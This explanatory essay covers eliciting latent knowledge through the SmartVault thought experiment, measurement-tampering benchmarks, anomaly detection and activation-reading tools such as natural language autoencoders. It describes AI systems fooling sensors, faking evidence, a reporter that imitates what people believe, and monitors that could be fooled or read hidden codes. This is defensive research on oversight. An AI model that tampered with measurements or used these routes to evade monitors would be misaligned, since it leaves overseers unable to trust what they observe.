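Christiano and colleagues consider it a sensible precaution to install more independent sensors, such as cameras that watch the other cameras, but they give two reasons for not relying on sensors alone. First, whether a given set of sensors is good enough depends on how capable the AI is, and a sufficiently capable one might fool them all. Second, they consider it dangerous to run a system that is always searching for ways to fool its owners, who then have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI.

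Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* improves on the engineer's idea. The predictor learns to predict every sensor, but the search scores plans on only some of them. For example, the search might use the camera and ignore a scale under the pedestal. If the predictor then predicts that the camera will show a diamond and the scale will read zero, people know the plan involves tampering.

The search isn't set up to prevent this, because its score depends only on the camera. A plan that fakes the camera alone scores the same as one that also fakes the scale. If faking the scale would take any effort that could instead make the picture more convincing, the search will favor plans that fake only the camera. This argument is stronger than the engineer's because it requires only that the held-out sensor play no part in the score, not that it be hard to fool.

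An outside thief is different, since they may want to fool everyone. Wentworth suggests using details the thief doesn't know about. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw and the picture over the lens doesn't, the later footage won't match the earlier. This doesn't help against a thief who has studied the diamond closely.

Readers of the essay raised two further problems. One is that a single action can accidentally fool both the sensors used in the score and those held out of it. A screen placed in front of two neighbouring cameras, far enough away to cover both views, hides the pedestal from both, even if the plan was to block only one. With a grid of cameras, the easiest plan might be to make a counterfeit diamond, which would also fool any held-out cameras. Held-out sensors therefore work best when they measure something quite different from the others.

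The other problem is that the check becomes less reliable with repeated use. Wentworth accepts that people can use it to detect failure but not to learn how to succeed. If they redesign the vault each time the check catches it, they are selecting for vaults that pass. Suppose the held-out sensors catch 90% of the designs that tamper. If half of all designs tamper, then out of every 100, 50 honest designs and 5 that tamper will pass, so a design that passes is honest with probability 0.91. But after a long run of failures, people might conclude that 95% of their designs tamper. In that case, 5 honest designs and 9.5 that tamper would pass out of every 100, so a design that passes would be honest with probability only 0.34.

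The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers training a reporter with extra sensors. People would see the extra readings before labelling each example, so they would catch tampering that the camera missed. But a reporter could learn to predict all the readings and then work out what a person who saw them would believe. Such a reporter would still be a human simulator, although it would imitate a better-informed person.

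A possible workaround is to train the predictor on sensors in random positions, each with a description, and then have it predict what a sensor that nobody installed would have shown. The predictor has never had to do this in training, and if it can tell which sensors exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. If the vault's AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, the faked reading may also be the correct answer, because the extra sensor would have shown it.

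People could also ask another AI to suggest an experiment that would expose any tampering, such as building an X-ray machine. However, the experiment could tamper with the sensors and create false evidence that something was wrong, so people might trust only short experiments. In the Alignment Research Center's example, if an AI tampers for $10N + 100$ steps, exposing it takes $N$ steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering therefore takes 10 steps. Exposing 2,100 steps takes 200, which is long enough for an experimenter to fake the evidence in a room where nothing had been tampered with. People who trusted only short experiments would then judge the most thoroughly altered room to be the safest.

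The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible. Because they are, held-out sensors aren't a guarantee, but someone with a real vault and today's AI would be foolish not to use them.

### Python programs that remove a diamond

Christiano and colleagues reported no experiments on the vault. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into a test for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example in their main dataset is a short Python program that begins with a list, called a vault, containing a Diamond object. A "protector" then takes one to four actions and a "robber" takes three to five. The program ends with three print statements that serve as sensors. They print the highest shine of anything in the vault, the highest hardness, and a text description of the contents, which should include the word "Diamond".

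In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as the Diamond and replaces the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber then removes the Diamond, but all three sensors still indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, and call it a real positive when all three sensors indicate a diamond that is there.

A language model first learns to predict what the sensors will report. The task is then to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, using two sets of examples. In the 5,000 trusted examples, nobody tampers, so the sensors are always right. In the 20,000 untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake, but these aren't labeled as real or fake during training. In the other half, at least one sensor reports no diamond. The trusted set corresponds to the times when a weak AI ran the vault, and the untrusted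 set to the times when people couldn't follow what was happening.

Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a real success above a faked one:

$$\text{score} = P\left(d(x_{\text{real}}) > d(x_{\text{fake}})\right)$$

Here $d$ is the detector's rating, and $x_{\text{real}}$ and $x_{\text{fake}}$ are a real and a fake positive picked at random. Statisticians call this score the AUROC. Suppose three real positives get ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two fakes get 0.7 and 0.3. The real one has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the score is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

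Their most successful method overall uses failed attempts at tampering. If a program fakes the shine and the description but not the hardness, the sensor readings conflict, so people can tell that something went wrong without knowing where the diamond is. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal numbers, to tell such examples from trusted ones. The hope is that the probe will also detect tampering that fools all the sensors.

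A second method trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, and relies on the fakes looking stranger than the real ones. A third removes the direction in the internal numbers that corresponds to "all sensors positive", then trains a probe on what is left, using the trusted set. A fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, trains the model to predict each sensor's reading on every example, but to predict the combined result only where it can't have been faked.

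Roger and colleagues also tested these methods on three other datasets. In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain sum of money. GPT-4 also judged what an auditor would find and whether the AI would really earn the money, so the answers treated as true are GPT-4's own judgments. In the second, a list of rules determines how to edit a text. For instance, if the text contains an example, the editor adds joy, predictions and a reference to a film. The sensors check for these three features, but other rules can add similar ones. The third dataset consists of programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

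| Dataset | What the detector should find out | Sensors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the Diamond is still in the list | Three print statements | All four methods beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether the AI earned the money | The bank's website, a phone call, the transaction records | The three probes beat the baselines, and the probe for failed attempts did best |
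| Text properties | Whether the text met the last rule's condition | Three features of the edited text | The probe for failed attempts beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Five to ten tests | No method clearly beat the simplest baseline |

The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the methods came to it on the diamond data. They write in their account of the results that no method came close, but in their summary table four methods "come close to matching" it, and in the discussion they describe the best ones as almost matching it. The appendices give scores of 0.93 for the probe based on failed attempts, 0.91 for the probe that looks for strangeness and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. These are good scores for detectors that never saw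 a labelled fake, but even the best one ranked a fake above a real success in about 7% of pairs.

A detector also needs a cutoff. Roger and colleagues modelled the ratings as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real successes, and chose a cutoff meant to let 5% of the fakes through. With their best probe, the cutoff let 3.8% through. They could do this without labels because the two groups formed separate clusters, which might not happen with messier data.

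### What the detectors had learned

Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols in the diamond data with arbitrary letters, and the scores stayed much the same. They take this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and little on prior knowledge of Python. A model may learn which code snippets tend to occur with faked sensors without tracking what is in the vault, so the results don't show that a probe had found a variable for the diamond.

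A variant of the story data produced something very like the human simulator. Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be consistent and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe for failed attempts then stopped working. They explain that if a model already represents whether an overseer would find evidence, a probe may pick up that variable instead of the tampering itself. Both variables fit the training examples, because every failed attempt in them left evidence. Training the whole model from scratch on the same task worked much better, with scores of 0.9 to 0.95 for some versions. They suggest that learning to predict the sensors had biased the first model toward representing what the overseer would find.

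The probe also depends on failed tampering attempts leaving evidence. In the text-editing and function datasets, sensors often disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering. A program with an ordinary bug, for instance, will pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between the tests isn't evidence of tampering. The methods did worst on these two datasets, though Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether the methods or the data are responsible.

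None of the detectors was tested against an agent trained to evade it, a test that Uesato and colleagues' detector failed. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend training agents that have an incentive to avoid detection.

Asking the language model whether the diamond is there would work on some of the datasets, and Roger and colleagues got the true answers for the stories this way. But language models learned to answer questions from text that people wrote, and nobody has written answers that require more than human understanding. Roger and colleagues therefore expect that in the cases that matter most, a model would answer with what people would think, as the human simulator does.

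### Looking for an unusual reason

Another proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant to avoid the question of which variable stands for the diamond. The method, which Christiano described in 2022, examines how a model arrives at a prediction and raises an alarm if the process is unusual.

In a trusted program, all three sensors indicate a diamond because the diamond is there. A model that predicts them well might work out once whether the diamond is there and use the answer for all three. In the program with the rock, the three readings have different causes. The rock accounts for the hardness, and two replaced functions account for the shine and the description. Roger and colleagues imagine a robot that understands how the model makes its predictions on trusted programs but has no concept of a diamond. It sees how the model predicts the first sensor and has to guess the other two.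 If the diamond is real, the robot recognises the usual calculation and expects the other sensors to agree, but if the reading is faked, it finds a calculation it has never seen and can't tell what the others will show.

Exclusion fine-tuning is a simple attempt to use this idea, but the result on the diamond data gives it little support. Training the combined prediction on the same examples without the rest of the procedure scored 0.90, about the same as the full method's 0.89. Roger and colleagues conclude that their explanation probably isn't why the method worked.

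An unusual reason can also be a good one. A stronger AI might protect the diamond in a way that never occurred in the trusted examples, such as by moving the whole pedestal into a safer room. The model's calculation would then be unfamiliar even though the diamond was fine. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar calculation would limit the vault to plans people already understood, which would defeat the purpose of using a stronger AI.

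The opposite difficulty is that the model may do the same calculation whether or not there is tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that in some sense "doesn't know" whether its sensors show the truth, and so couldn't answer honestly. Wentworth describes how this might arise: if a thief can copy the diamond perfectly, the footage will be the same with or without a theft, so the predictor doesn't need to work out whether there will be one. Everitt and colleagues made a similar point about belief states. No reporter could then read the answer from the predictor, because the predictor never calculated it. Wentworth still expects that people could, in principle, use the predictor's model of the world to do the missing calculation themselves.

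### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations, the numbers it calculates while turning input into output. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives some of these numbers and a question in ordinary language. It learns from tasks with known answers, such as working out which words came before or after the point where the numbers were taken, or what instructions the other model had received.

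The most relevant test is whether an oracle can find something that isn't in the text, since people can read the text themselves. *Activation Oracles* passed a version of this test. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never came up in its conversations.

This is progress on the vault problem, but an oracle is still a reporter trained on questions that people can answer. The researchers could also check the answers because they had planted the secrets themselves. The test doesn't show how an oracle would handle a fact that no person knows, such as the weakness in the transistors.

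Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labelled answers altogether. They use two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a passage of English. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the passage and tries to recover the activation. The two train together to make the error small:

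$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that a description can't be checked directly against an activation because nobody knows what the activation really encodes. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if the activation can be rebuilt from it. No person supplies the answers, so the training never directly rewards a description for matching what people believe, which is what gave the human simulator its advantage.

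Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to examine the model and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

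But the score rewards descriptions that identify an activation, whether or not they are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the method recovers about 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations for three Claude models, and notes that this figure comes from comparing vectors, not claims. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "the room is quiet" whenever the predictor's activation represented a picture over the lens. The reconstructor could learn to turn this phrase back into the right activation, and the score would be high even though a reader would learn nothing about the picture. Both copies start out understanding ordinary English, which makes such a code less likely, but the score doesn't prevent one.

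*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that some of the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the model's input, and that the rate of such claims doesn't fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the descriptions become more informative with training. Both can be true, since a description can contain more correct details without containing fewer invented ones.

Even a correct description may not come from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the objection, called text inversion, that a verbaliser might reconstruct the text the other model was reading and then comment on that text. A description of the vault would then contain only what a careful person could have gathered from the plan and the footage. The paper applies verbalisers to versions of a model that researchers had trained to hint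 at a secret word without ever saying it. The versions receive the same message from the user, so at that point only their activations could reveal which word each one is hiding.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a related limitation of its own experiments, which don't distinguish between reading an activation and guessing its content from the situation. The verbaliser might be able to guess because it starts as a copy of the model it describes, and so processes situations in a similar way.

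Other tools read out single concepts. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a model's activations affect its output, averages this over many examples, and uses the result to list words that a given activation stands for. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) introduced a version that more reliably picks out the intermediate variables a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A list of words is also limited, because if a lens showed "diamond" and "camera" for the vault's predictor, people still wouldn't know whether the predictor was predicting a diamond or a picture of one.

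Anthropic has made such tools a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that its interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

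The SmartVault would need an extremely reliable tool of this kind because its search would use the tool's output to choose plans. Suppose a tool wrongly reports a working camera for 1% of the plans that involve tampering. As a monitor for an AI that rarely tampers, it would miss one case of tampering in a hundred. But if the vault's search considered 1,000 plans that involved tampering, about ten would pass, and the vault would carry out one of them if its footage looked better than that of any plan without tampering.
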